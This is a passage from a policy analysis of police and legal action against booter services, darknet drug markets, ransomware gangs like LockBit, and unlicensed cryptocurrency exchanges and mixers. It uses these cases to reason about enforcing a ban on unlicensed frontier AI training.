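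Differences between countries make it less likely that attacks fell by coincidence. After the seizure of Webstresser, then the largest booter, attacks fell significantly on targets in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but not on targets in Russia. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, so booter users there had less to fear. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

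Two of the drops in the table followed court cases, but several other sentences had no measurable effect. One was the two-year sentence a British court gave in April 2017 to a 19-year-old whose booter had reportedly launched 1.7 million attacks. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about sentences does not consistently reduce attacks, which fits the wider research on the severity of punishment.

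The longest-lasting drop came after HackForums, a large hacking forum, removed the section where booters advertised. The owner removed it after a telephone conversation with an FBI agent, without any seizure. Customers then found it harder to learn which booters worked, so the forum was a chokepoint, at least until its users gathered elsewhere.

### The British adverts

From late December 2017 to June 2018 the NCA bought Google adverts aimed at people in Britain who searched for booters. The adverts told them that DDoS attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

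Attacks rose in both Britain and the United States during 2017. Collier and colleagues put the two countries on a common scale and found that the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 to about zero while the adverts ran, but the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. British and American booter users speak the same language and often use the same forums, so the American figures are a reasonable guide to what would have happened in Britain without the campaign. Most attackers seem to pick victims in their own country, so adverts shown only in Britain could affect attacks on British targets.

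British attacks stayed flat until August and then began to grow again. That is an impressive result for so little money, but it comes from one advertising campaign in one country. Police elsewhere in Europe later ran similar adverts, with mixed results.

The adverts corrected a widespread belief among booter users that booting was harmless and effectively legal. They did not raise anyone's chance of punishment, so they hardly count as deterrence in Becker's sense. They seem mainly to have kept new customers out rather than persuaded existing ones to stop, since British attack numbers held steady and a mass exit would have made them fall.

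### AlphaBay, Hansa and Dream Market

Online drug markets have a longer history of takedowns and involve more money. They operate on the "darknet", which people reach through software that hides their location. Sellers mail the drugs, and buyers pay in cryptocurrency, which the market usually holds until the parcel arrives. Because neither side can go to court, buyers rely heavily on ratings from earlier customers.

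By 2017 AlphaBay was the largest such market, with more than 200,000 users and about 40,000 sellers by the US Justice Department's count. Its Canadian founder, Alexandre Cazes, had once left a personal email address in the site's welcome messages. Thai police arrested him in Bangkok on 5 July, and AlphaBay went offline without explanation. Many users suspected that the owners had run off with their money.

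When AlphaBay disappeared, thousands of its users moved to a rival called Hansa, where registrations rose about eightfold. They did not know that Dutch police had been running Hansa since 20 June, after German officers arrested its two administrators. The police altered the site to record passwords and to copy buyers' delivery addresses before the software encrypted them. They also deleted the photographs of goods for sale so that sellers would upload new ones, some of which contained data showing where they were taken. On 20 July the authorities closed Hansa and announced what they had done. They had collected about 10,000 delivery addresses outside the Netherlands, and Dutch officers visited some domestic buyers at home.

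*Lost in the Dream?* (2018), by Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh, tracked the sellers to Dream Market, the largest market left. Sellers from AlphaBay tended to keep their old names and encryption keys, which let customers recognise them, while those from Hansa were more likely to change both. Sellers who changed identity for fear of what the police had learned on Hansa lost their valuable ratings, but they kept selling drugs.

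Police had already closed several markets at once in November 2014, when Operation Onymous shut Silk Road 2.0 and led to 17 arrests. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni found that for around two months, the number of active dealers fell and drug purchases fell somewhat less. Collier and colleagues summarise their study as finding no observable long-term effect on the trade.

Severe punishment did no better. In May 2015 an American judge sentenced Ross Ulbricht, the founder of the original Silk Road, to life in prison without parole. The sociologist Isak Ladegaard tracked sales on the surviving markets and found that they rose after the news. The most likely reason is that many people learned from the coverage where to buy drugs. The sentence may have frightened some would-be founders of new markets, which Ladegaard's sales data could not show, but plenty of people still started them. President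 Trump pardoned Ulbricht in January 2025.

### Both markets in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 a German-led operation closed Archetyp, a drug market with about 600,000 users, and Spanish police arrested its alleged administrator in Barcelona. Many of its customers moved to a competitor, Abacus, which vanished a few weeks later, apparently with their deposits. The analytics company Chainalysis estimated that darknet markets took in a little over $2 billion in 2024, down from about $2.3 billion the year before. Drug buyers have put up with police raids and theft by administrators for more than a decade. According to *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), a study of ways to sabotage illegal trade, sites that police take down still reappear under different names.

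Police now put more effort into acting against booters. In April 2026, a joint action by more than 20 countries seized 53 domains and led to four arrests (Paganini, *Operation PowerOFF*, 2026). Databases from seized booters contained more than three million user accounts, and the authorities sent warnings to about 75,000 users. Europol, the European Union's police agency, says the campaign is now in a "prevention phase" (The Brussels Times, *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust*, 2026). This phase includes adverts aimed at young people, the removal of more than 100 links from search results, and warnings attached to the public record of cryptocurrency payments.

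In September the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a DDoS-for-hire service that advertised itself as the "longest-running". The department had already seized one of its domains in 2022, according to *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026), but the site survived and by one estimate had more than 550,000 users. Greig reports hundreds of attacks since 2022. *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) reports hundreds of thousands, which is more plausible given that many users.

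It is hard to tell whether the booter trade as a whole is growing. Divya (2026), in *Hackers Launch Over 18 Million DDoS Attacks in Three Months, Cloudflare Reports*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million DDoS attacks in the third quarter of 2026. Cloudflare's figure for the same quarter of 2025 was 5.9 million. Yet a month before the 2026 quarter ended, Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, wrote that attacks might be becoming fewer but more intense, and that policing had had some effect. Each company sees only attacks on its own customers. Many of the largest attacks also come from botnets (networks of hijacked devices), not all of which belong to booters.

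### Why supply returned

Jailing a burglar prevents most of the burglaries that person would have committed, but when police jail a drug dealer, someone else can earn money by selling to the same customers. Criminologists call this replacement. Alfred Blumstein used the argument in the early 1990s to explain why the United States had imprisoned so many dealers with so little effect on the drug trade. In such a market, the law has to deter potential replacements as well as current sellers.

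Booters are easy to replace. A new domain costs about $10, and some owners buy several in advance. The reflectors belong to other people and stay online whatever happens to the website. The software is also easy to get, because hackers have leaked the code of many booters, and owners who quit sometimes sell their code. After the May 2023 seizures, the median time between registering a new domain and reopening was two hours.

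Many people are also willing to try running these services, since a bored customer can become an owner. Other criminal services also have many willing sellers. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026) examined Telegram advertisements for the hosting, email and other infrastructure that cybercriminals rent, and found that the most active seller posted only 3.43 per cent of them. Arresting that seller would hardly affect the supply.

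The threat of prison is too small to deter many people who run booters. Vu and colleagues checked 207 booters over two years, and in the largest operation of that period American and British authorities charged or arrested seven alleged owners. If each booter had one owner, an owner's chance of being charged or arrested was about 3.4 per cent. A Texan who ran a booter received nine months in prison in 2024. Multiplying that sentence by the chance of being caught, as Becker does, gives an expected punishment of about nine days in prison for two years in business. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because other countries make arrests too, but the Justice Department has charged only 12 people for facilitating these services in eight years.

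Owners of booters, the websites that sell cyberattacks, are far more likely to lose their website than to go to prison. The takedowns in December 2022 shut half the working booters, which lost most of their visitors. But demand for attacks hardly changed, because a new group of teenagers takes up online gaming every year, so any owner who quit left customers for the next one.

Replacement could also happen in AI, since the users and investors of a company that obeyed a ban would look for another one. But entry would cost much more. A training run just large enough to fall under the Sanders–Casar pause would need about $90 million worth of chips, and nobody could replace a seized data centre in 19 hours.

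A booter's attack suppliers and payment methods are harder to replace than its website. Many small booters resell attacks that they buy wholesale from bigger ones. In the traffic that reached the seized domains, ten suppliers accounted for 97 per cent of these wholesale requests. When police seized Webstresser in 2018, several smaller booters stopped working, probably because they had depended on it. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had used PayPal switched to bitcoin. vDOS probably stayed profitable even so, and it kept operating until police arrested its owners.

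### What discouraged owners and customers

The seizures scared some owners. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 23 never returned. Two of their owners quit openly and advertised their code or looked for freelance work, while the others left quietly. The day after the seizures, one owner wrote on Telegram that the income was "risky and unsustainable" and that more police action was coming. The operator of a popular booter directory also shut it down, although the FBI had not seized it. These people had not gone to prison, and most had not been arrested, so this looks like deterrence.

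The owners who remained after the first round of takedowns were presumably those least worried about the risk, which would explain why every booter targeted in the second round, in May 2023, came back.

Police achieved more by damaging trust. Before the December seizures, the NCA set up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. They received 7,001 visits in two months. At their peak on 30 December, they drew about a third as many visits as all the seized and reopened domains combined, but interest faded within about a week. In March 2023 the NCA revealed that the sites were fake, which gave anyone who came across an unfamiliar booter reason to wonder who ran it. Messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels had already fallen from about 1,000 a week to 300 after the December seizures. HackForums users had mostly scoffed at the British police five years earlier,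 but more of them now talked about the risk of arrest.

The Hansa operation worked on the same principle, and it probably did more damage because the police kept what they learned. Sellers on any later market had to consider that its administrators might be police officers and that an old customer might already have given the police a name. *How to Disrupt a Market* tested a different way to undermine trust in an online experiment with a simulated market. Stopping some deliveries made the market less efficient and reduced sellers' earnings. When a parcel doesn't arrive in a real drug market, the buyer can't easily tell whether customs seized it or the seller cheated them.

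Warnings worked best on casual customers. Fewer than 3 per cent of visits to the seized booters came through a public proxy or similar service that would hide the visitor's address, and none came through the software that drug buyers use. People who take so few precautions either don't know that they are committing a crime or don't expect anyone to care. Warning them is cheap and spares teenagers a criminal record. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary of their 2025 study, says it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals.

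Few people who broke a law against unlicensed training would be casual offenders in need of a warning, since frontier developers have lawyers. The effect on suppliers and staff might carry over, because they have less to gain from a training run than its owners do. A cloud company or an engineer who suspected that a project was illegal might refuse to work on it, just as the directory's operator shut the site down without waiting for the FBI.

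## Ransomware gangs and the countries that shelter them

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers offer to sell the key needed to open them. Most gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them on a "leak site". Ransomware is harder to deter with the threat of prison than booters are, because a successful gang earns tens of millions of dollars and many of the leading figures live in Russia, out of reach of Western police. Police crippled the largest gang, LockBit, in 2024, but other gangs took over much of its business, and the number of victims claimed by gangs reached a record in the third quarter of 2026.

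### Suppliers and affiliates

LockBit used a model called ransomware-as-a-service. A core group wrote the software and ran the leak site, and independent hackers known as affiliates used this platform to attack victims (OCCRP, *International Operation Targets Notorious LockBit Ransomware Group*, 2024). LockBit's administrator typically took 20 per cent of each ransom and the affiliate kept the rest, according to the alleged administrator's indictment (Krebs on Security, 2024).

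An affiliate can buy entry to a network that an "initial access broker" has already hacked. The average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures in Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026).

This arrangement lets a gang grow quickly, but, like a darknet market, it relies on trust. Affiliates have to believe that the core group will pay them and protect their identities. Victims won't pay unless they expect a working decryption key and think the gang might delete their data.

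By 2023 LockBit accounted for between a quarter and a third of all ransomware attacks, according to Trend Micro's *Auswirkungen der Operation Cronos auf LockBit*. American prosecutors put the ransoms at $500 million or more and count more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries, according to SC Media's *Law enforcement indicts mastermind behind LockBit ransomware gang*.

### Operation Cronos

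On 19 February 2024 the NCA, the FBI and police from about ten other countries took control of LockBit's systems. They shut down 34 servers in eight countries, according to Quorum Cyber's *LockBit ransomware operation disrupted by global law enforcement agencies* (2024). The World Economic Forum's *LockBit* (2024) reports that they also froze 200 cryptocurrency accounts, obtained more than 1,000 decryption keys and arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine. American prosecutors charged two more alleged affiliates, both Russians whom they could not arrest.

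The police gained access before announcing anything and used it to embarrass the gang. They turned LockBit's leak site into a site about LockBit, with the same countdown clocks the gang had used to frighten victims. Affiliates who logged in found a message that the police had all the information on the servers. The police exposed nearly 200 affiliates and revealed that LockBit had broken its promises about anonymity and deleting data, according to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026).

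The administrator, who called himself LockBitSupp, was so confident of staying anonymous that he offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his name. On 7 May 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a 31-year-old from the Russian city of Voronezh, and imposed sanctions. An American grand jury had indicted him on 26 counts, which carry up to 185 years in prison, and the US government offered $10 million for information leading to his arrest, according to OCCRP's *US Charges LockBit Ransomware Mastermind, Offers $10M Reward* (2024).

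In a statement, the US Department of Justice also alleged that Khoroshev had contacted the police after the February raid and offered his services in return for information about rival gangs. "Give me the names of my enemies," he allegedly asked. If affiliates believed this, they had to wonder whether he might give the police their names.

### LockBit's attempts to return

LockBit had a new leak site within a week, about as quick a return as the booters managed, but it never recovered its position. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of the gang's methods and finances, notes that LockBit stayed active throughout 2024 but cites an estimate that its revenue fell by almost 80 per cent. In May 2025 an unknown hacker broke into its affiliate system and published thousands of its negotiation messages, which is unlikely to have reassured anyone thinking of joining.

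The gang launched LockBit 5.0 in September 2025 and asked new affiliates for a deposit of only about $500. This seemed to work for a while. *The State of Ransomware* (Check Point Research, 2026) counted 163 claimed victims in the first quarter of 2026, which put LockBit in fourth place. But the number fell in each of the next two quarters and LockBit dropped out of the top ten, according to *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026). RansomLook's *Lockbit5* page counted 18 victims posted in the 30 days to 22 August.

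LockBit also changed its targets. Americans used to make up more than half of its victims, but only 21 per cent in early 2026, when the share across all gangs was about 50 per cent. Victims in Italy, Brazil and Turkey accounted for some of the difference. Check Point suspects that the gang is avoiding countries that pursue it, though it may instead have recruited affiliates who work in other places. If Check Point is right, American enforcement protected Americans partly by moving the crime to other countries.

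### Where the affiliates went

In May 2024 the NCA said the number of active LockBit affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 since the raid. Some may have given up crime. According to the seized records, as many as 114 of the original 194 had never made money from LockBit, and they had little reason to stay once the police knew their usernames.

The more successful affiliates had other gangs to choose from. RansomHub filled the gap that LockBit left, then abruptly stopped operating in April 2025, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025*. Its rival Qilin recruited former RansomHub affiliates and became the most active gang. The founder of The Gentlemen, which came second to Qilin in the third quarter of 2026, had worked with LockBit and two other gangs before joining Qilin, then left in a dispute over about $48,000 in unpaid commission.

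Others work alone. Tim Mitchell of the security company Secureworks told Computer Weekly that LockBit's affiliates had scattered to new schemes or begun operating independently. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), by the negotiation firm Coveware, reports that "lone wolves" made up 6 per cent of the firm's cases in the third quarter of 2026, as many as any gang.

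Nobody has published a study that follows all 194 affiliates, so the number who quit for good is unknown. The known careers suggest the raid mostly removed people who had earned little, while the rest moved to other gangs. Specific deterrence would have required the skilled hackers to stop too.

### Ransom payments and victim counts

Chainalysis estimates ransom payments by tracing cryptocurrency to addresses it has linked to gangs. It keeps finding addresses after it publishes a total, so payments in the latest year nearly always look lower than they were. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* notes, for example, that Chainalysis raised its 2022 figure by 24 per cent within a year.

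| Year | First estimate of payments | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | $900 million or more expected |

Ransomware payments fell by 29 per cent in 2024, the year of Operation Cronos, according to revised estimates. Chainalysis reports a further fall of 8 per cent in 2025, but it compares the first estimate for 2025 with the revised one for 2024. Payments rose slightly if the first estimates for both years are compared. Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026) reports that TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, also found little change and put the 2025 total at around $850 million.

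The number of claimed victims, by contrast, has risen. Check Point counted 977 on leak sites in the first quarter of 2024, 2,122 in the first quarter of 2026 and a record 2,830 in the third quarter of that year. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 that quarter, also a record.

Estimates of the increase vary widely. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 6,256 victims for the first half of 2026, up 45 per cent on a year earlier. inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) reports that Bitdefender found 4,641 for the same period, up only 6 per cent. The victim lists come from the gangs themselves, which have an interest in appearing active. The response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied them from other gangs' sites.

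Leak-site counts can also rise because fewer victims pay, since gangs mostly publish the names of those who refuse. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 organisations and list every one that doesn't pay. If 28 per cent pay, the gangs list 720 names. If 20 per cent pay, they list 800, which is 11 per cent more with no extra attacks. The payment rate Coveware reports fell by roughly that much between early 2024 and late 2026, but leak-site counts more than doubled, so refusals explain only a small part of the increase. Extortion attempts have probably grown a good deal, though the size of the increase is unknown.

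### Police, backups and refusal to pay

In 2019, 85 per cent of ransomware victims paid, according to Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026). The share of victims who paid, as measured by Coveware, was down to 28 per cent by the first quarter of 2024, according to ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025). It was a little over 20 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the decline had already happened before Operation Cronos, which took place halfway through the first quarter of 2024.

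(Chainalysis has a different series, in which the rate was still 63.8 per cent in 2024 and then fell to about 28 per cent in a single year, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Coveware's figures cover only its own clients, but they come from cases the firm actually handled, and a gradual decline is easier to believe.)

Better backups partly explain why victims refuse to pay. A company that can restore its files doesn't need the decryption key, and Arete credits backups along with software that stops intruders before they finish. But backups don't help against the threat to publish stolen data. Gangs have responded by relying more on theft without encryption, yet most victims of theft also refuse to pay. Coveware says this is because victims usually have to report the breach anyway and can't check whether the thieves have deleted the data.

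Police helped show that paying a gang doesn't guarantee it will delete stolen data. When they opened LockBit's servers, they found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted, which gave companies' lawyers hard evidence for what they already suspected. Another gang's chat logs, leaked in 2026 apparently without police involvement, similarly identified several victims who had paid to keep their names secret. Policing therefore led to some of the refusals to pay, though nobody has measured how many.

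The seized decryption keys also saved some victims from having to choose between paying the ransom and losing their files. The FBI said in June 2024 that it had more than 7,000 of these keys. Once police have a key, the gang loses its hold over the files it encrypted, which is a form of incapacitation.

By a rough calculation, LockBit's collapse would explain less than a third of the fall in ransom payments between 2023 and 2024, unless 2023 was a far better year for LockBit than its average. If it extorted $500 million over about four years, it took in about $125 million a year, and an 80 per cent fall would have cost it $100 million. Total payments fell by about $358 million. LockBit's share of that drop would be smaller still if some of its lost income went to other gangs.

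LockBit's main rival, BlackCat, shut down in March 2024, soon after the raid. It had apparently kept a $22 million ransom that it owed partly to an affiliate. The FBI had seized BlackCat's websites three months before the shutdown, so police pressure may have encouraged the theft, but the money alone would have been a sufficient motive.

### What indictments and sanctions can do

Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. If Khoroshev thinks he has a 1 per cent chance of serving the maximum of 185 years, his expected punishment is less than two years in prison, against an alleged income of about $100 million. Doubling the maximum would make no practical difference to him. American prosecutors would have much the same problem with an AI developer working in a country without a ban.

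An indictment does impose one nearly certain penalty, since the accused can no longer safely travel beyond Russia and a few friendly countries. For someone rich enough to holiday anywhere, that is a real loss, though a mild one compared with prison. Once a wealthy criminal's name and home town are public, they are also an obvious target for local extortionists, including corrupt officials.

Sanctions freeze any property Khoroshev has in the countries that impose them and ban him from travelling there, which may affect him very little. They have more effect on people who might pay him. An American company that sends money to a sanctioned person can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the recipient was, so insurers and professional negotiators tend to refuse to take part. The sanctions that the United States imposed on the Russian gang Evil Corp in 2019 made its work harder but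 did not stop it. Its members kept changing the name of their software to hide who was collecting the ransoms, and some eventually became LockBit affiliates.

By the end of 2024, prosecutors in New Jersey had charged seven people over the LockBit ransomware. Three were in custody after arrests in Canada, Arizona and Israel. The other four were in Russia, which did not hand over any of them. Another suspected member was arrested in 2024 at the request of French investigators while he was on holiday outside Russia. In cases like these, an indictment can still lead to an arrest years later if the suspect makes one careless trip abroad.

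Even hackers who are caught don't always serve their full sentences. In 2014, American agents seized Roman Seleznev, a Russian hacker who stole credit-card numbers, while he was on holiday in the Maldives. A court sentenced him to 27 years in prison, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

Police can arrest suspects who live within their reach. In an operation against the KillSec gang, reported in October 2026, police took over its leak site, arrested three suspects and identified a teenager as an alleged leader (Kovacs, 2026, *Police Shut Down KillSec Ransomware, Identify Alleged Teen Leader*).

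A safe haven also lasts only as long as the government finds it convenient. Russian authorities tolerate ransomware gangs partly because the gangs generally avoid Russian victims. But in January 2022, when Moscow was negotiating with Washington over Ukraine, Russian police arrested members of the gang REvil, and courts later convicted several of them. In late 2024 prosecutors in Kaliningrad charged Mikhail Matveev, one of the four LockBit suspects in Russia. These cases are too rare and too political to frighten most affiliates, but they show that a foreign government can make punishment certain where an American indictment does not.

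### Higher costs or a reshuffle

Check Point says that when police disrupt a gang, its affiliates commonly scatter, and the gangs that escaped recruit them and grow. The victim counts support this. So does Corsin Camichel, founder of the tracking service eCrime.ch, who told Chainalysis that disrupting one group no longer guarantees a meaningful effect on the rest.

Chainalysis itself is more optimistic. It concedes that police action has not drastically reduced the number of attacks but argues that it has raised the attackers' costs, especially when police target the hosting companies and other services that many gangs share. Gangs now work harder for about the same money. The payment figures fit that description, although victims' decisions probably contributed more to this change than police action did.

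Some researchers' claim that the police also broke up the market into smaller gangs is harder to establish. The top ten gangs' share of claimed victims fell from 68 per cent in early 2024 to 57 per cent in late 2025, then rose to 71 per cent in early 2026 and fell to 49 per cent by the third quarter. A raid in February 2024 can't easily explain such swings two years later.

The evidence for distrust is stronger, because LockBit kept its software and its alleged leader and still couldn't rebuild. It could replace servers in days, but it had no quick way to persuade experienced affiliates that their names were safe. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of an earlier gang, Conti, likewise identified the affiliate structure and the leaders who recruit and manage staff as good points for disruption. El Español's *Dos años infiltrado en el mayor grupo de ransomware* (2026) reports that LockBit turned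 down Jon DiMaggio, a researcher posing as a young recruit, but let him stay in the chat, where he learned what could break a deal between affiliates.

Gangs can protect themselves by working only with people they know. Play, one of the larger gangs, is a closed group. Leaked chats showed that The Gentlemen had a core of about nine people, although it also uses a wider network of affiliates. A developer secretly training a frontier model would find it harder to involve so few people, because the project would need many suppliers, any of whom could go to the police.

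## Prosecutions of unlicensed cryptocurrency businesses

The owner of a cryptocurrency exchange, where customers buy and trade digital money, has a lawful business to protect, unlike a ransomware gang. An exchange needs banks, app stores and investors, which it can have if it follows the rules. Several of the largest exchanges still served Americans for years without registering with the US government. Their prosecutions are the closest legal parallel to a law against unlicensed AI training, because the crime is running a business without permission and the defendants are real companies. Most of these exchanges eventually complied, although their executives received light sentences and President Trump later pardoned the best-known executives.

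### The offence of unlicensed money transmission

Under section 1960 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly runs, manages or owns even part of an "unlicensed money transmitting business" can go to prison for up to five years (OpenJurist, *18 USC 1960*). The definition of money transmission covers moving funds for the public "by any and all means" (reproduced by PolicyRisk). Since 2013, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has applied it to companies that accept cryptocurrency from one person and pass it to another. People who only spend their own coins don't have to register.

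Prosecutors can prove the offence by showing that the business lacked a licence in a state that makes unlicensed operation a crime, that it failed to register with FinCEN, or that it moved money the defendant knew to be connected with crime. If the charge concerns a missing state licence, a defendant is guilty even if they didn't know the state required one. That rule is harsher than the recklessness standard in the Sanders–Casar bill, and much harsher than the FRONTIER Act's requirement of wilfulness. *One-hour Money Laundering*, a law journal article, cites a commentator's 2002 prediction that the statute would become the new "prosecutor's darling".

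Federal registration is easy, because a business only has to file a free form with FinCEN, and officials don't judge whether it deserves to be registered. State licences are harder to get, because nearly every state has its own fees, financial guarantees and background checks. But the greatest burden on an exchange is often having to run an anti-money-laundering programme, which includes checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious transactions. The exchange also loses some customers when it asks for their passports.

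In several well-known cases, prosecutors therefore charged defendants with failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme, a crime under the Bank Secrecy Act, rather than with failing to register. The exchange BitMEX and its founders pleaded guilty to that offence. So did Changpeng Zhao, the founder of Binance, while Binance also admitted failing to register, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Changpeng Zhao*.

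Prosecutors bring few cases under section 1960. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, counted 14 prosecutions and 20 convictions between October 2025 and May 2026, including cases against businesses unrelated to cryptocurrency. Nobody knows how many unlicensed businesses there are, so these figures don't show how likely one is to be punished.

### BitMEX

Around 2014, Arthur Hayes, Benjamin Delo and Samuel Reed founded BitMEX, which let customers bet on the price of bitcoin. The company claimed to have left the American market in 2015, but Hayes knew the withdrawal was a sham, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Founder And CEO Of Off-Shore Cryptocurrency Derivatives Platform Sentenced*. Until at least August 2017, BitMEX told customers on its registration page that their first and last names were "not required". It also lied to a bank about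 a subsidiary's purpose so that it could move millions of dollars through the US financial system, according to the same office's *Global Cryptocurrency Exchange BitMEX Fined $100 Million For Violating Bank Secrecy Act*.

In October 2020 prosecutors charged BitMEX's three founders and its first employee, Gregory Dwyer. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued at the same time and asked for permanent trading bans, according to its *Release Number 8270-20*. Customers withdrew nearly 30 per cent of the exchange's bitcoin, CoinDesk reported. BitMEX brought forward its deadline for customers to prove their identity from February 2021 to November 2020, and by January it said it had verified all its customers.

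The charges sped up BitMEX's identity checks, but the exchange had already announced them in August 2020, and a company executive told CoinDesk that work on them had taken more than a year. News of a CFTC investigation had come out in July 2019, according to The Block's *Crypto derivatives exchange BitMEX is set to implement know-your-customer procedures*. The investigation may therefore have influenced BitMEX more than the indictment did, though BitMEX attributed the change to an industry trend.

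It is even harder to say how much business BitMEX lost because of the charges. By mid-January 2021 it held 62 per cent less bitcoin than in March 2020, according to The Block's *BitMEX's bitcoin balance has dropped more than 60% since March 2020* (2021). But part of that fall followed a market crash in March, and rivals that didn't ask for identification were already taking BitMEX's customers before the charges. Some of the unlicensed trade probably moved to those rivals. A before-and-after comparison of one company can't separate these causes.

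None of the four defendants went to prison. A judge gave Hayes six months of home detention, two years' probation and a $10 million fine. The others received probation, and Delo's sentence let him return to Hong Kong, potentially within days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *BitMEX Co Founder Sentenced to Probation on US Compliance Charge*. In January 2025 BitMEX was fined $100 million, on top of $130 million in earlier civil penalties against it and its executives, according to McDermott's *Making Sense of BitMEX's $100 Million AML Penalty*.

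### Binance

Binance opened in 2017 and quickly became the world's largest exchange, with more customers from the United States than from any other country. In 2019 it announced that it would block Americans and opened a separate American exchange. It then worked to keep its biggest American customers on the main site, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. Executives planned to help these customers open new accounts in the names of offshore companies, and staff phoned some to encourage them to supply information suggesting they lived elsewhere. Changpeng Zhao, the chief executive, told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

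In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to three charges, including unlicensed money transmission. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, accept an outside monitor for three years and leave the American market completely. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, resigned and paid a $50 million fine. He faced up to 10 years in prison, though observers expected no more than 18 months, according to InvestmentNews' *Binance to pay $4.3B in settlement as firm, CEO plead guilty*. Prosecutors asked for three years, and in April 2024 the judge sentenced him to four months.

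Binance, like BitMEX, introduced identity checks before it pleaded guilty. It began to require identification from all users in August 2021, more than two years before the plea, but let existing customers trade without it until May 2022. By then it was under investigation in the United States. Britain's financial regulator had warned consumers about Binance in June 2021, and in July Barclays and Santander stopped their customers from sending it money. The timing suggests that banks and regulators did at least as much as the criminal case to bring about the checks.

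Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users between 2017 and 2022. By Becker's reasoning, a $4.3 billion penalty outweighs that profit only if the chance of paying it exceeds about 37 per cent. The incentive to break the law was larger than that profit alone, because American trading also helped attract customers everywhere. Merrick Garland, then attorney general, said Binance had become the largest exchange "in part because of the crimes it committed". It was still the largest in November 2026, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*.

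Two other large exchanges, KuCoin and OKX, pleaded guilty to unlicensed money transmission in early 2025 and agreed to pay about $297 million and $504 million, respectively. KuCoin had introduced identity checks in 2023, after learning it was under criminal investigation. Its plea agreement required it to leave the United States for at least two years. OKX opened a licensed American exchange within two months of its plea, which suggests it wanted American customers enough to pay the fine and accept the rules.

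### Tornado Cash and Samourai Wallet

Privacy tools are a much harder target. Anyone can read the record of bitcoin or Ethereum payments, so people who want to hide where their money came from use a "mixer". Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum and other networks, takes equal deposits from many people into a shared pool. Each depositor can later withdraw to a new address by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The program runs on the network itself, and in 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or stop the pools.

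In August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, saying criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the service, but they were not a prosecution for unlicensed money transmission. Because every deposit is public, researchers have measured what followed better than they have for any of the exchanges. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits fell by about 83 per cent, but that 487 addresses still deposited about $62.6 million in the first eight weeks.

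Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, tracked Tornado Cash on three networks until June 2025. Weekly transactions fell by more than 90 per cent on all three within a month of the US Treasury's sanctions in August 2022, and stayed low even after the Treasury lifted them in March 2025. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, put the fall on Ethereum at about 72 per cent. The drop was too sudden to be explained by that year's general slump in cryptocurrency. But users may have moved to other tools that Cristodaro and colleagues couldn't observe, so nobody knows how much mixing stopped.

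The two teams also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that every Ethereum pool except the largest eventually held more than it had before. Cristodaro and colleagues say the Ethereum pools together lost more than two thirds of their value within 18 months. Yet subtracting withdrawals from deposits in their table leaves about 148,000 ether (Ethereum's currency) in June 2025, down from somewhat more than 200,000 at the peak. People used the mixer far less, but it still held enough money to hide users' funds.

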